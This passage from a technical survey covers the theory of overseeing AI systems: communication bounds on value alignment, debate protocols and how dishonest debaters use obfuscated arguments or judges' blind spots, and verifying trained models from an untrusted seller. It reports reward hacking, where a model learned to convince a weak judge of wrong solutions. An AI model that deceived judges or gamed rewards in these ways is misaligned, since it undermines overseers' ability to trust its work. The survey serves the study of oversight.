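The factor N² comes from adding up the communication needed for every pair of agents. Adding it up this way is doubtful for sums, because one exchange can serve many pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but if nine of them send their numbers to the tenth, who sends back the total, they need only 18 messages. The communication needed to agree on a sum therefore grows at most in proportion to N, and a proof of the squared factor would need a different kind of objective. Nayebi doesn't put much weight on the squared factor either. In a post about the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to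 the First Formal Corrigibility* (Nayebi, 2025), he calls the number of values the more fundamental bottleneck, since AI systems need to agree with people but not with one another, which already reduces N² to N.

### An algorithm that always reaches agreement

Nayebi also gives a method that works for any objectives. It takes them one at a time, in three steps.

1. The agents pass their expected scores around a network. Until their beliefs are compatible with a common starting point, every N messages or so surprise at least one agent, who can then rule out some states. Each agent can be surprised in this way fewer than D times, so about N² × D messages are enough.
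2. They adopt the common starting point.
3. They go on announcing their expected scores. These now move like a random walk with steps of about ε, and because scores stay between 0 and 1, the walk soon runs out of room.

Over all M objectives, the number of messages is at most of order

M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε² × δ²).

The bound stays the same if the agents announce only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact scores.

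Suppose the patient's number and the AI's number are both whole percentages, so each has 100 possible values and D is 10,000. With five treatments, the first term is 200,000 messages and the second is 16 billion, before constants. But the patient and the AI could tell each other their numbers in 70 bits, at seven bits per number. The minimum for this example is therefore between 27 and 70 bits. The general algorithm's guarantee is much weaker because it has to cover every possible objective.

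Nayebi describes his upper and lower bounds as closely matching. They match only in part, and only for a narrower class of methods, in which the agents first construct a common starting point in a prescribed way and no single bit may shift anyone's odds by more than a fixed factor. For these methods he proves a lower bound of

Ω( M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε)) ) bits,

where ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. This grows with D, like the first term of the upper bound. Nothing matches the second term, which is the 16 billion in the example. The class also excludes the 70-bit solution, because a patient who states her number outright reduces the odds of the other 99 values to zero.

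### Agents with limited computing power

Real agents can't calculate exact expectations over a large number of states, so in a second version of the model, agents can only score states one by one and draw samples from each other's beliefs. To interpret a message, an agent simulates what the sender would have said in many possible cases, which involves simulating the sender's own simulations. The upper bound on the time this takes grows exponentially with D.

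The proof also holds when messages contain a little random noise, as long as large errors are rarer than small ones, so it does not cover noise that makes all errors within some range equally likely. For ε = 0.01, the noise can be at most 0.0005 wide, which requires messages far more precise than any human rating. The model does not cover a shared bias, like the taxpayers' misreading of a rule.

Nayebi illustrates the exponential growth with two agents who share a starting point and have one objective, with ε = δ = ½. They must converse so that an outside observer can hardly tell them from ideal reasoners. The bound on the number of basic operations has about 19 trillion digits, compared with 80 digits for the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is an upper bound for one method that meets one demanding standard, so it doesn't show that the agents need anything like that many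 operations, although the post presents it as the amount of resources needed. For the same values of ε and δ, the formula behind the general lower bound gives a negative number of bits, so it doesn't require the agents to communicate at all.

### Does the bound rule out "all human values"?

The general lower bound is proportional to M, which alone doesn't make agreement intractable. A million unrelated values would take about 5.5 million bits between one person and one AI. If each bit were a yes/no answer given at the pace of the human in Pong, answering them all would take 51 days without a break, which is a lot for one person but not for a society.

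Nayebi then reaches intractability by letting M grow as fast as D. In the worst case, each state of the world has its own objective, and the number of states is exponential in the number of facts that describe them. Suppose 40 yes/no facts about a patient's case can affect how she feels about a treatment. They combine into about 1.1 trillion situations. If each situation has a separate, unrelated objective, the minimum is six trillion bits, which would take about 150,000 years at the same pace.

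The theorem no longer applies if the objectives share structure, because its proof needs each objective to have its own private numbers. Suppose the patient's and the AI's numbers in each situation are both weighted sums of the 40 facts, each with weights that total at most 1. Stating each weight to the nearest 0.0005 takes 11 bits and keeps the error in every sum to at most 0.01. The patient and the AI then need only 440 bits each, or 880 in all, to agree about all 1.1 trillion situations, even though M is still 1.1 trillion.

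The bound depends on how many value systems are possible. A thousand unrelated objectives with 50 distinguishable values each make 50¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and the minimum number of bits is the logarithm of that number. If people's values can be written down in K bits, this counting argument gives a minimum of at most K bits, however many objectives someone names.

Human values must compress to some extent. People judge new situations without difficulty, and nobody can have learned a trillion separate verdicts one at a time, since a life of 80 years has about 2.5 billion seconds. Nayebi is pessimistic because people may agree in some parts of the state space and disagree in others, which would break it into pieces that have to be settled separately. The theorem doesn't establish how many pieces there are, which is an empirical question. Even if values have a short description, learning them may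 still require a lot of oversight if the learner can't ask the questions that would reveal that description quickly, as in the search for one forbidden action.

In the discussion below the post, a commenter suggested that a language model might learn most of what there is to know about human values from its training text, so people would only have to point to the right part of what it has learned. Nayebi replied that the lower bound still applies "regardless of where the bits are paid". The commenter agreed, but pointed out that 30 trillion words and word fragments of training text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

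Both are right, but the commenter's point matters more for the cost of oversight. Learning from text that people have already written takes no new queries. That text is more than a hundred times larger than the six trillion bits needed in the worst case, though this helps only if it contains the relevant information. Supplying the pointer may still be difficult, because text is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it.

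### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Nayebi bases this claim on two results. One is the lower bound that grows with the number of states, D, which holds only for the narrower class of methods. The other concerns agents with limited computing power who learn about each other by sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ by only a small amount ν, in some cases they must draw on the order of 1/ν samples before they can send the first message. Nayebi then makes ν as small as e^(−D), so the number of samples grows exponentially with D.

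With 1,000 states, that ν is about 10^(−434). An average state has a probability of one in 1,000, so it takes about 1,000 samples to observe it once. The exponential number of samples comes from choosing an event far rarer than that. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a difference of ν in beliefs can change an expected score by at most 10^(−434). Two agents who ignored this difference would still agree to within any practical ε.

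Less extreme cases are a problem because random samples tend to miss rare harms, and a system trained to maximise a learned reward may steer towards the states where that reward is wrong. But the agents in Nayebi's model don't maximise anything, and they exchange messages about a world that none of them is trying to change. The theorems can therefore show that sampling leaves rare states unchecked, but not that a system will find and exploit them.

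The claim also depends on the scores of rare states being unrelated to those of common ones. In the example with the 40 facts, the weights determine the value of every situation, including those that no sample will ever contain. The propositions state only that hard objectives exist, so many others could also be easy, whereas the post argues that the bounds apply to all bounded objectives and that no reward is therefore unhackable everywhere. An overseer who knew that her objective was a weighted sum could rule out errors larger than 0.01 everywhere. If she only hopes that it is one, she has no such guarantee, and a system that optimises hard will seek out the states where that assumption is least accurate.

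### Few objectives and the cases that matter most

In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi summed up his advice as compressing the objectives and "compressing" the state space. Compressing the objectives means choosing a few values for each use. For example, the developers of a coding agent can require complete, working, well-documented code without first settling moral philosophy.

Where a more general standard is needed, he proposes *corrigibility*, which means accepting human correction and shutdown. His version ranks five objectives for the agent, from highest to lowest: defer to people, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and pursue its task. The agent may never give up any amount of a higher objective for a gain in a lower one. He proves that the best policy under this ranking is corrigible in a formal model of an agent with an off-switch.

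The general lower bound is very small for five objectives, which is a reason to doubt that M captures the difficulty. One commenter proposed adding "don't kill all the humans" to the list. Nayebi answered that the fourth objective already covers it, since killing everyone would remove so many future chances to intervene. The list stays short because each objective covers a great deal, but the agent still has to learn what counts as irreversible in a very large number of situations, so the difficulty shifts from M to D.

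To address this, Nayebi advises developers to give up on uniform coverage of the state space and concentrate on safety-critical cases, testing the system on them through long interactions designed to bring out failures. This can save many queries, as flagging the misleading tax questions did. But someone must know in advance which cases are critical, and the bounds don't cover the number of queries needed to identify them.

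## Judging a debate between two AI systems

An overseer who doesn't know where an AI system's work is likely to be wrong can have a second AI system look for the mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 and called it *debate*. One system, the defender, gives an answer and argues for it, and another, the critic, argues against it. A human judge decides who wins, and training rewards the winner. In complexity theory, both systems would be called provers and the judge the verifier. The judge trusts neither system, but each gains by exposing the other's false claims.

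*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about a large change to a company's software. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the calculation, and the critic disputes a step that calls a library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up a version number, although she could not have reviewed the whole change.

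### A million steps, 23 bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the *debate query complexity* of a yes/no question as the smallest number of bits a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict, provided the debater on the right side plays well. The judge may read bits of the question's input and of the debate transcript. Text that the debaters write but the judge doesn't read isn't counted, however long it is.

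Suppose the question is whether an odd number of a million switches are on. A judge without help has to read every switch, because any one of them could change the answer. In a debate, the defender goes through the switches in order and records after each one whether the count so far is odd or even. If the defender's final answer is wrong, at least one entry doesn't follow from the previous entry and the switch between them, and the critic names that entry. Naming one entry in a million takes 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The judge reads 23 bits in total: those 20, the entry, the previous entry and the switch. If the entry doesn't follow, the critic wins. Otherwise, the defender wins.

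This technique, *cross-examination*, works for any computation made up of steps that each combine two bits. The judge reads at most log₂(number of steps) + 3 bits, which is at most 33 bits for a billion steps.

The same paper proves that she can't do much better. The first bit she reads is always in the same place. Its value decides which of two places she looks at second, the first two values decide among four places for the third, and so on. If she reads 19 bits, she can look at no more than 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287 different places across all possible debates, so there are at least 475,713 switches she never reads. Flipping one of these switches changes the right answer but not the game, so the same side wins either way and her verdict is wrong in one of the two cases. Any question that depends on all of a million inputs therefore needs at least 20 bits. A judge who may toss coins and be wrong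 a third of the time still needs about 17.

For the switches, then, the minimum is between 20 and 23 bits. Raising the lower bound for other questions is hard, because showing that some explicit, efficiently computable question with a million inputs needs 26 bits would also prove that computing its answer takes at least eight million steps. The best lower bound on steps that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite would give about five million.

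Cross-examination also shortens the judge's own work. If she would follow a fixed procedure to evaluate a long debate, the defender can write out the steps of that procedure too, and the critic can point to a faulty one. The judge then needs to read only a constant times log n bits, where n is the size of the input, to settle any question that a debate of polynomial length can settle. This covers all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes astronomically long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits needs "only around 20 queries" however complex the problem is. This is overstated, because 20 is the lower bound and the upper bound grows with the length of the judge's procedure. If the procedure takes n³ steps, she may have to read 63 bits, which is still very few.

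### What the count assumes

Twenty of the 23 bits only give the address of the step to check, and software could follow it for the judge. She then has one step to check, and the model assumes that she never gets it wrong. This is reasonable in the model, where each step is a logical operation on two bits. It is less reasonable for a step such as "this study has no serious flaw", and the paper leaves open how human value judgements would change the bit count.

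In the theorem, the debaters also have unlimited computing power. This hardly matters for the switches, because the critic only needs to recount them. But for the hardest problems the theorem covers, the debaters would have to search through more possibilities than any computer could examine. One of the debaters also has to argue for the right side. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and that real systems may not meet either condition.

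A weak verifier can check very long computations by questioning a single prover, but the classical proofs of this need the exact code of the computation. Nobody has such code for human judgement, so theorists who study oversight treat it as a black box, and under that assumption the classical theorems are false. Cross-examination by a second prover still works, because the second prover can point to a disputed judgement and the judge can put that one question to a person.

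### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyzes debates in which the honest debater has only a realistic amount of computing power. In the protocol, the defender carries out an agreed procedure and writes down every step, and the critic may point to one of them. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the procedure takes, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on the length of the task. For example, raters checking a contract written by an AI system would read the same number of sentences whether it had ten pages or a thousand.

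People don't all give the same answer, so a second version of the protocol works with probabilities. Suppose the defender reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study, claiming that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic disputes this claim, human raters judge only whether the study has a clear flaw. The defender wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

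The required accuracy depends on a number K. If K is 5, changing the probability of every human answer by one percentage point changes the probability of the final result by at most five points. The number of human answers needed grows with K², and with the constants printed in the protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the one disputed question. An error of a few points does little harm at K = 1, so a tighter analysis could probably reduce this number a great deal. It couldn't make the protocol practical for a task whose result depends on every judgement being exactly right, because K can then be as large as the number of steps. The protocol saves human work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 100 for a review with 10,000 steps.

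Its main drawback is the amount of writing, since the defender must set out every step of the argument in a form that a person could check. In the software example, the defender must write documentation that answers in advance any criticism a reviewer could make.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the original proposal, the defender splits its claim into a few sub-claims, the critic picks one, the defender splits that one, and so on until the judge can check the chosen sub-claim. With ten sub-claims in each of six rounds, there are a million possible end points, but the judge checks only one and nobody has to write out the rest.

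This works if the critic can tell which sub-claim is false. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how it fails, after the problem had come up in experiments. Suppose the defender claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the claim is false, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them. The defender splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The critic knows that at least one of these sub-claims is false but not which, so it has to guess, and then guess again when the defender splits the chosen range. Its chance of following the smaller factor through 300 rounds is one in 10³⁰⁰. An argument like this, which lets the defender win with a claim that both sides know to be false, is called an *obfuscated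 argument*.

In prover-estimator debate, from the paper with the software example, the critic estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. The defender then chooses which estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side can tell which, the critic gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the defender picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. After a second such round, it is off by 0.01. The defender's reward is proportional to the error it identifies, so the defender gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

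Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a critic with sufficiently more computing power than the defender can always produce good enough estimates. How much more their proof requires depends heavily on q, the number of sub-claims in each split, because the bound on the critic's work contains the factor 2^(3q). That factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99.

An honest defender can count on winning only if its argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ% when each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most 1%. A defender that has only an unstable argument for a true claim loses on average, so the protocol errs towards rejecting good arguments. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun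 found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

The guarantee against false claims holds on average over many questions but may fail on a particular one. The critic's winning strategy also depends on the defender's, so training has to let the critic keep adapting.

### Ninety-nine papers

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a protocol without these two weaknesses. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that does social science research and claims that a statistical assumption is justified. The judge will accept this claim if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Say there are 99 papers, and the defender claims that 66 of them are correct and support it.

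If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 sub-claims are false. The critic doesn't have to know which ones. If it picks one of the 66 at random, the probability that it is false is at least 17/66, or slightly more than one in four. Checking ten random papers exposes the defender with a probability of at least 96%.

Now suppose the defender claims only 50 supporting papers, a bare majority. One false sub-claim is enough to overturn the conclusion, so a random pick exposes the defender only one time in 50. Being 95% sure takes 48 checks, and being certain takes all 50. (The 49 papers that the defender doesn't count on its side need no check, because adding supporters would not overturn the conclusion.)

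*Fractional block sensitivity* measures this difference. It is also written ρ because it turns out to measure the same thing as stability. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total, and ρ is the smallest total weight that allows this. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, just under 4. Li and colleagues work with exact fractions and get 4. With 50 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. If a conclusion requires all of q sub-claims to be true, ρ is q.

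Before the debate, everyone agrees on the rule for combining sub-claims and on a limit for ρ. In each round, the defender splits the current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If ρ is above the limit, the defender loses immediately. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. After d rounds, where d is now the depth of the debate, the judge checks the remaining claim.

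Suppose the defender's conclusion is false. Its answers about the sub-claims must then contain enough errors to overturn that conclusion, and these errors have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. The critic therefore picks one of the errors with probability at least 1/ρ. The defender must then defend another false claim, and the same argument applies to the next round. After d rounds, the judge faces a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

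With 99 sub-claims in each split and a depth of 5, the full tree has 99⁵ end points, or about 9.5 billion. If ρ is 4 at every level, each debate exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so about 3,070 debates are enough for 95% confidence. With bare majorities at every level, ρ is 50, and the minimum probability falls to 1/50⁵, or 1 in 312.5 million.

An honest defender always wins these debates if it has an argument below the limit and can answer its own sub-claims. Obfuscation no longer helps a dishonest defender, because the critic never has to find the flaw. The claim that the 600-digit number is prime requires every range to be free of factors, so with a limit of 4, a defender that splits the search into ten ranges loses immediately. It would lose even if the number were prime. The defender would have to find a less fragile argument, and for some true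 claims there may be none. A mathematical proof whose 1,000 lines must all be right has a ρ of 1,000. For such claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest proofs that a computer can verify, which would leave debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

### Why no protocol needs far fewer checks

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order ρ^d for every protocol that works with a given tree of sub-claims and treats human judgement as a black box. The proof uses two worlds that a checker can hardly tell apart.

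The argument starts with a single level and compares two worlds. In the first, all 66 papers are sound and the conclusion is true. In the second, 17 of the papers, picked at random, are false, which makes the conclusion false. A checker asks m questions about the papers, choosing each in light of earlier answers and anything the defender says. Each paper has a 17/66 chance of being among the 17, so the probability that the checker asks about any of them is at most m × 17/66. There must then be at least one particular set of 17 for which the probability is no higher than this. If the checker doesn't ask about any paper in that set, it receives the same answers in both worlds and gives the same verdict. A checker with one question therefore gives the same verdict in both worlds at least 74% of the time, although the correct verdicts are opposite.

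For other rules of combination, 1/ρ replaces 17/66. This follows from linear programming duality, by which the smallest total weight equals the largest total weight that one can spread over the overturning sets so that the sets containing any given sub-claim have a combined weight of at most 1. If one draws an overturning set at random, with probability proportional to its weight, it contains any given sub-claim with probability at most 1/ρ.

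With several levels, making a paper false means altering some of the claims that it rests on. Within each altered paper, the same argument picks out a set of claims that gets at most a share 1/ρ of the checker's attention there. Each level divides the checker's chance of noticing by ρ, and after d levels that chance is at most m/ρ^d. A checker that is right 95% of the time in both worlds has to behave differently in at least 90% of cases, which requires

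m ≥ 0.9 × ρ^d.

For ρ = 4 and a depth of 5, that is 922 checks. The protocol's 3,070 is within a factor of four of it.

The bound applies to a particular argument tree, so a defender can lower it by finding a more robust argument for the same conclusion. It also assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different and that the answer to one gives no information about the others. Like Nayebi's bound for many objectives, it can fail if the answers share a structure that someone can exploit. Li and colleagues conclude the same about their own model. Theorists will have to drop the black-box assumption in some way to do better than ρ^d.

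### Who does the checking

People need not make all 922 checks. The proof treats the judge and an honest critic as a single checker and counts the questions that either asks. In the training setup that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, only the judge's questions go to people. When a debater needs a human judgement, it predicts the answer from what it has learned about people. Their protocol would settle the tree of 99⁵ end points with one human check, but the debaters would have to work through billions of predicted judgements to find the right end point to check.

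An AI system that predicts human judgement well can therefore replace most of the judge's checks. Suppose the critic runs the 3,070 debates on predicted answers and calls the judge only when a prediction contradicts the defender. If the predictor wrongly contradicts 1% of true claims, the judge gets about 31 false alarms and, if the conclusion is false, about three real ones on average in the worst case, so she makes about 34 checks instead of 3,070. Once the system is in use, the 2023 proposal needs no human judges, and users trust the defender's answer unless the critic objects.

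Training the predictor also requires labels and comparisons, though one predictor can serve many debates. A worse problem is that the predictor may learn people's blind spots along with their good judgement, in which case it would miss the same false claims as the judge.

The debaters need training too. The theorems guarantee that a winning strategy exists, but not that two systems will find it by playing against each other. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that must learn the judge's standards from one verdict per debate, without ever seeing the true answers. In some of its examples, opposed debaters never learn, while two that cooperate make only a constant number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts also cause more mistakes than wrong training answers do in ordinary learning. If the debaters would make ten mistakes with a perfect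 judge, 1,000 wrong verdicts can force on the order of 10,000 mistakes. A learner that is shown the answers directly, with 1,000 of them wrong, would make not much more than 1,000 mistakes.

### When people misjudge a step

The paper on debate query complexity calls its result "strong theoretical support" for overseeing AI by debate. The theorem shows that the amount a person reads need not grow in proportion to the task. But when there are fewer checks, the outcome depends more on each one, and in cross-examination it depends on a single check.

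Suppose people misjudge one step in 10,000, and they all misjudge the same steps. A transcript of a million correct steps then contains about 100 that they would call wrong, and a dishonest critic needs to point to only one of them to win. A dishonest defender can also place its error in a step that people would wrongly accept. A majority vote corrects random mistakes but not shared ones, such as when most taxpayers misread the same rule.

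Picking sub-claims at random makes such mistakes harder to exploit but doesn't make them harmless. In the tree with ρ = 4 and a depth of 5, suppose people always misjudge the same 1% of claims at the bottom. An honest defender then loses about 1.0% of its debates, and a dishonest one may lose only about 1.1%. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence takes about 120,000 debates instead of 3,070. This works only if the judge knows that the rate of misjudged claims is exactly 1%. If she knows only that it is between 0.5% and 1.5%, no number of debates is enough. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed judges who are wrong on some subset of questions as an open problem.

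Experiments suggest that real judges fall far short of the ideal judge, who is always right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%. In a separate group, people who questioned a single AI advocate went from 51% to 49%, so having an opposing AI seems to matter. If every judge were right 58% of the time on every question, independently of the others, a majority vote would need about 115 judges to be right 95% of the time.

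AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. This matters because the large reductions in human work come from using an AI system in place of people.

Training tests a judge harder than a single debate does, because the debaters can learn what persuades the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong solutions, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the true answers. But in early runs the critic wrote ever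 longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, which also cut off explanations that might have helped the judge.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can establish the right answer with accurate statements and still steer how the judge interprets the evidence. A judge who reads 23 bits is hardly exposed to this, but the exposure is much greater for one who reads a full exchange of arguments, as the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment did.

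### Tasks that don't break into checkable steps

All the protocols end with a claim that a person can judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that important questions about AI safety can always be broken down that far. Suppose an AI system has written an assessment of whether its successor would secretly pursue goals of its own. One sub-question might be how much we can learn about the successor from an experiment on a different, deliberately misaligned model. Experts can disagree about that, and splitting the question further may only produce more questions of the same kind. Debate still helps if each sub-question is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true for this sort of research.

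Their second objection is that the pieces of evidence may not be independent. Ten papers may each give good evidence that the successor is safe, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, together they are much weaker evidence than ten independent results. Random checks are good at catching false sub-claims that come in clusters, because a large cluster is easier to hit than a small one, but they don't help when each paper is sound and the mistake is treating them as independent. Li and colleagues assume a rule, agreed in advance, that gives the right conclusion whenever the answers to the sub-claims are right. For the 99 papers, that rule is a simple majority. For a safety assessment, someone would first have to work out how the pieces of evidence depend on one another, which Bowkis and colleagues count among the judgements people are likely to get wrong without noticing.

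## Checking a trained model with help from an untrusted one

In a debate, the judge settles one question at a time. An overseer may instead receive a trained model, such as a filter that chooses which of an AI agent's actions to block, and have to decide whether to rely on it for millions of cases. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes this as a sale. The seller has supposedly collected good data and trained a good model. The buyer tries the model and finds that it is right 80% of the time.

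She needs only 185 randomly chosen cases, labelled by people she trusts, to estimate the filter's error rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, however complicated the filter is. It is much harder to tell whether 80% accuracy is good, because people may disagree so much about these cases that no filter could do better, or a competitor's filter might be right 95% of the time.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced *PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification* to study this harder question. The seller is an untrusted prover, and the buyer is a verifier with little labelled data. If the prover is honest, she must, with high probability, end up with a rule whose error is at most ε above that of the best rule in an agreed hypothesis class. If he is dishonest, she may reject, but the probability that she accepts a worse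 rule must be small, even if he has unlimited computing power.

A cryptographic proof that the seller ran the promised training program would not be enough, because a program that runs correctly on skewed data still produces a bad model. But the problem becomes easy if the buyer knows that some rule in the class makes almost no mistakes. She then only has to check that the seller's rule also makes few mistakes, and the VC dimension d of the class doesn't matter.

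### Evidence that no rule does much better

Suppose the rules are price limits again, and the seller claims that no limit predicts a user's approvals well. He points out that 10% of all purchases cost less than $50 but the user refused them, and another 10% cost more than $50 but she approved them. Any limit of $50 or more gets the first group wrong, and any lower limit gets the second group wrong. Every limit therefore has an error of at least 10%, and the buyer can confirm this by checking only the two percentages.

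Goldwasser and colleagues call this a *certificate of loss*. For a single price limit, which is easy to learn anyway, it doesn't reduce the number of labelled examples the buyer needs. But they showed that for a rule made up of d separate limits and a fixed ε, the buyer can check all d certificates together with about √d labelled examples, while learning the rule takes about d. The certificates can understate the minimum error by a factor of two, so the buyer may end up with a rule with twice the error of the best one, plus ε.

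### A protocol step by step

*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2023) gives a protocol that removes the factor of two for rules that forbid up to d intervals. Suppose a company should avoid restarting its servers during up to 1,000 separate periods of the year, and its administrators sometimes disagree about whether a given moment is off-limits. The buyer wants a schedule of at most 1,000 forbidden periods that fits the administrators' judgements nearly as well as the best such schedule, with ε = 0.1.

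1. The seller collects many labelled moments and divides the year into 120,000 slots that contain equally many of them.
2. He sends the buyer a table with the share of "fine" and "not fine" labels in each slot.
3. The buyer collects a much smaller number of labelled moments and tests whether they fit the table.
4. If they don't fit, she rejects. If they do, she works out the best schedule for the table herself, without any more labels.

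A schedule of 1,000 periods has at most 2,000 start and end points, so it cuts through at most 2,000 of the 120,000 slots, and the table loses almost nothing by grouping together all the moments in a slot. If the seller's table is far from the truth, the test in step 3 will very probably detect it. If the table is only slightly wrong, the error it gives for any schedule is off by at most ε/2, so the schedule that looks best in the table has a true error within ε of the lowest possible.

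Step 3 reduces the number of labels the buyer needs. Building the table would take several labels in every slot, but testing it takes only enough labeled examples that some share a slot. She can then check whether the labels within a slot agree with each other as often as the table predicts. Shared slots appear early, for the same reason that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday, so the number of examples she needs grows with the square root of the number of slots. Ignoring constants, she needs about 10,000 labels, compared with 100,000 to learn the schedule unaided.

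The honest seller, however, needs far more labels than a learner would, because his table must be accurate enough to pass the test reliably. The protocol's bound on the number he needs grows as d²/ε⁴, which is 10 billion here. If people supply those labels too, the protocol saves the buyer work but greatly increases the total human work.

### Why the saving stops at the square root

Mutreja and Shafer also proved a lower bound. For every class of VC dimension d, a verifier who receives random labelled examples and must be prepared for any source of cases needs on the order of

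√d / ε²

of them, however capable the prover is. Learning unaided takes about d/ε². With d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, these are 100,000 and 100 million examples, with constants dropped. (The constants in the lower bound are well below 1, so the minimum it strictly guarantees is smaller.)

The proof compares two worlds with the same million equally common cases, which the rules in the class can label in every possible way. In the first world, every label is a fair coin toss, so every rule has an error of 50%. In the second, people give one label 60% of the time and the other 40%, with the more common label chosen at random for each case. The rule that picks the more common label in every case has an error of 40%. If the buyer accepts slightly less than 10 percentage points of excess error, a rule with an error of 50% is good enough in the first world but not in the second.

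The buyer can't tell from the seller's messages which world she is in, because a dishonest seller in the second world can send the same messages an honest one would send in the first. She has to rely on her own examples. A single label on a case doesn't help, since it is equally likely to be "yes" or "no" in both worlds. Two labels on the same case help a little, because they agree 52% of the time if people lean toward one answer and 50% if they don't.

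With 10,000 random examples, she expects about 50 pairs that share a case. The leaning adds one agreement to the expected 25, while chance typically shifts the count by three or four. With 100,000 examples, she expects about 5,000 pairs, and the leaning adds 100 agreements, nearly three times the typical effect of chance. Ten times as many examples give 100 times as many pairs, so the minimum grows with the square root of d rather than with d.

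This argument assumes that the buyer gets two answers about the same case only by chance. If she can ask many people about one case, on the order of 1/ε² answers would tell these two worlds apart. The theorem therefore sets no minimum for an overseer who can choose a case and ask several independent reviewers about it.

### Labels that never vary

The number of labelled cases the buyer needs can fall to about 1/ε if each case has a single fixed label, regardless of who labels it. In Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol for this situation, the buyer hides cases she has already had labelled among unlabelled ones.

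For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, she has 148 random cases labelled. She shuffles them into the many millions of unlabelled cases that learning would require and sends the whole set to the seller to label. If he gets any of the 148 wrong, she rejects. Otherwise, she trains a model on his labels. The seller can't tell which cases she knows, because they all come from the same source. If he mislabels more than 2.5% of the cases, the chance that he gets all 148 right is less than 2.5%. If he mislabels fewer, the resulting model is still within ε of the best.

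The 148 doesn't depend on d. The true labels don't have to follow a rule in the class either. When they don't, learning unaided can take on the order of 1/ε² labels. The seller's labels supply the rest of the information, and the buyer needs only enough of her own to catch him if he lies often.

With noisy labels, a mismatch no longer proves that the seller lied. If people split 60% to 40% on each case, an honest seller who passes on one person's answer disagrees with the buyer's labels 48% of the time. A seller who tosses coins disagrees 50% of the time, but so does an honest seller if people are evenly split. The buyer must therefore know how much people disagree to interpret the mismatches.

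In this protocol, the buyer still has to find the best rule for the labels, which can take an impractical amount of computation. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) lets the seller also find the rule and prove to her that he did it correctly. The number of labels she needs stays proportional to 1/ε for every finite class. But the honest seller may have to try every rule in the class, which no computer could do for a class as large as all circuits of a moderate size.

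### Results from 2026

Two papers from 2026 extend this work. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) start from the observation that the seller's description of the data only has to be accurate enough that every rule in the class has nearly the same error on the described data as on the real data.

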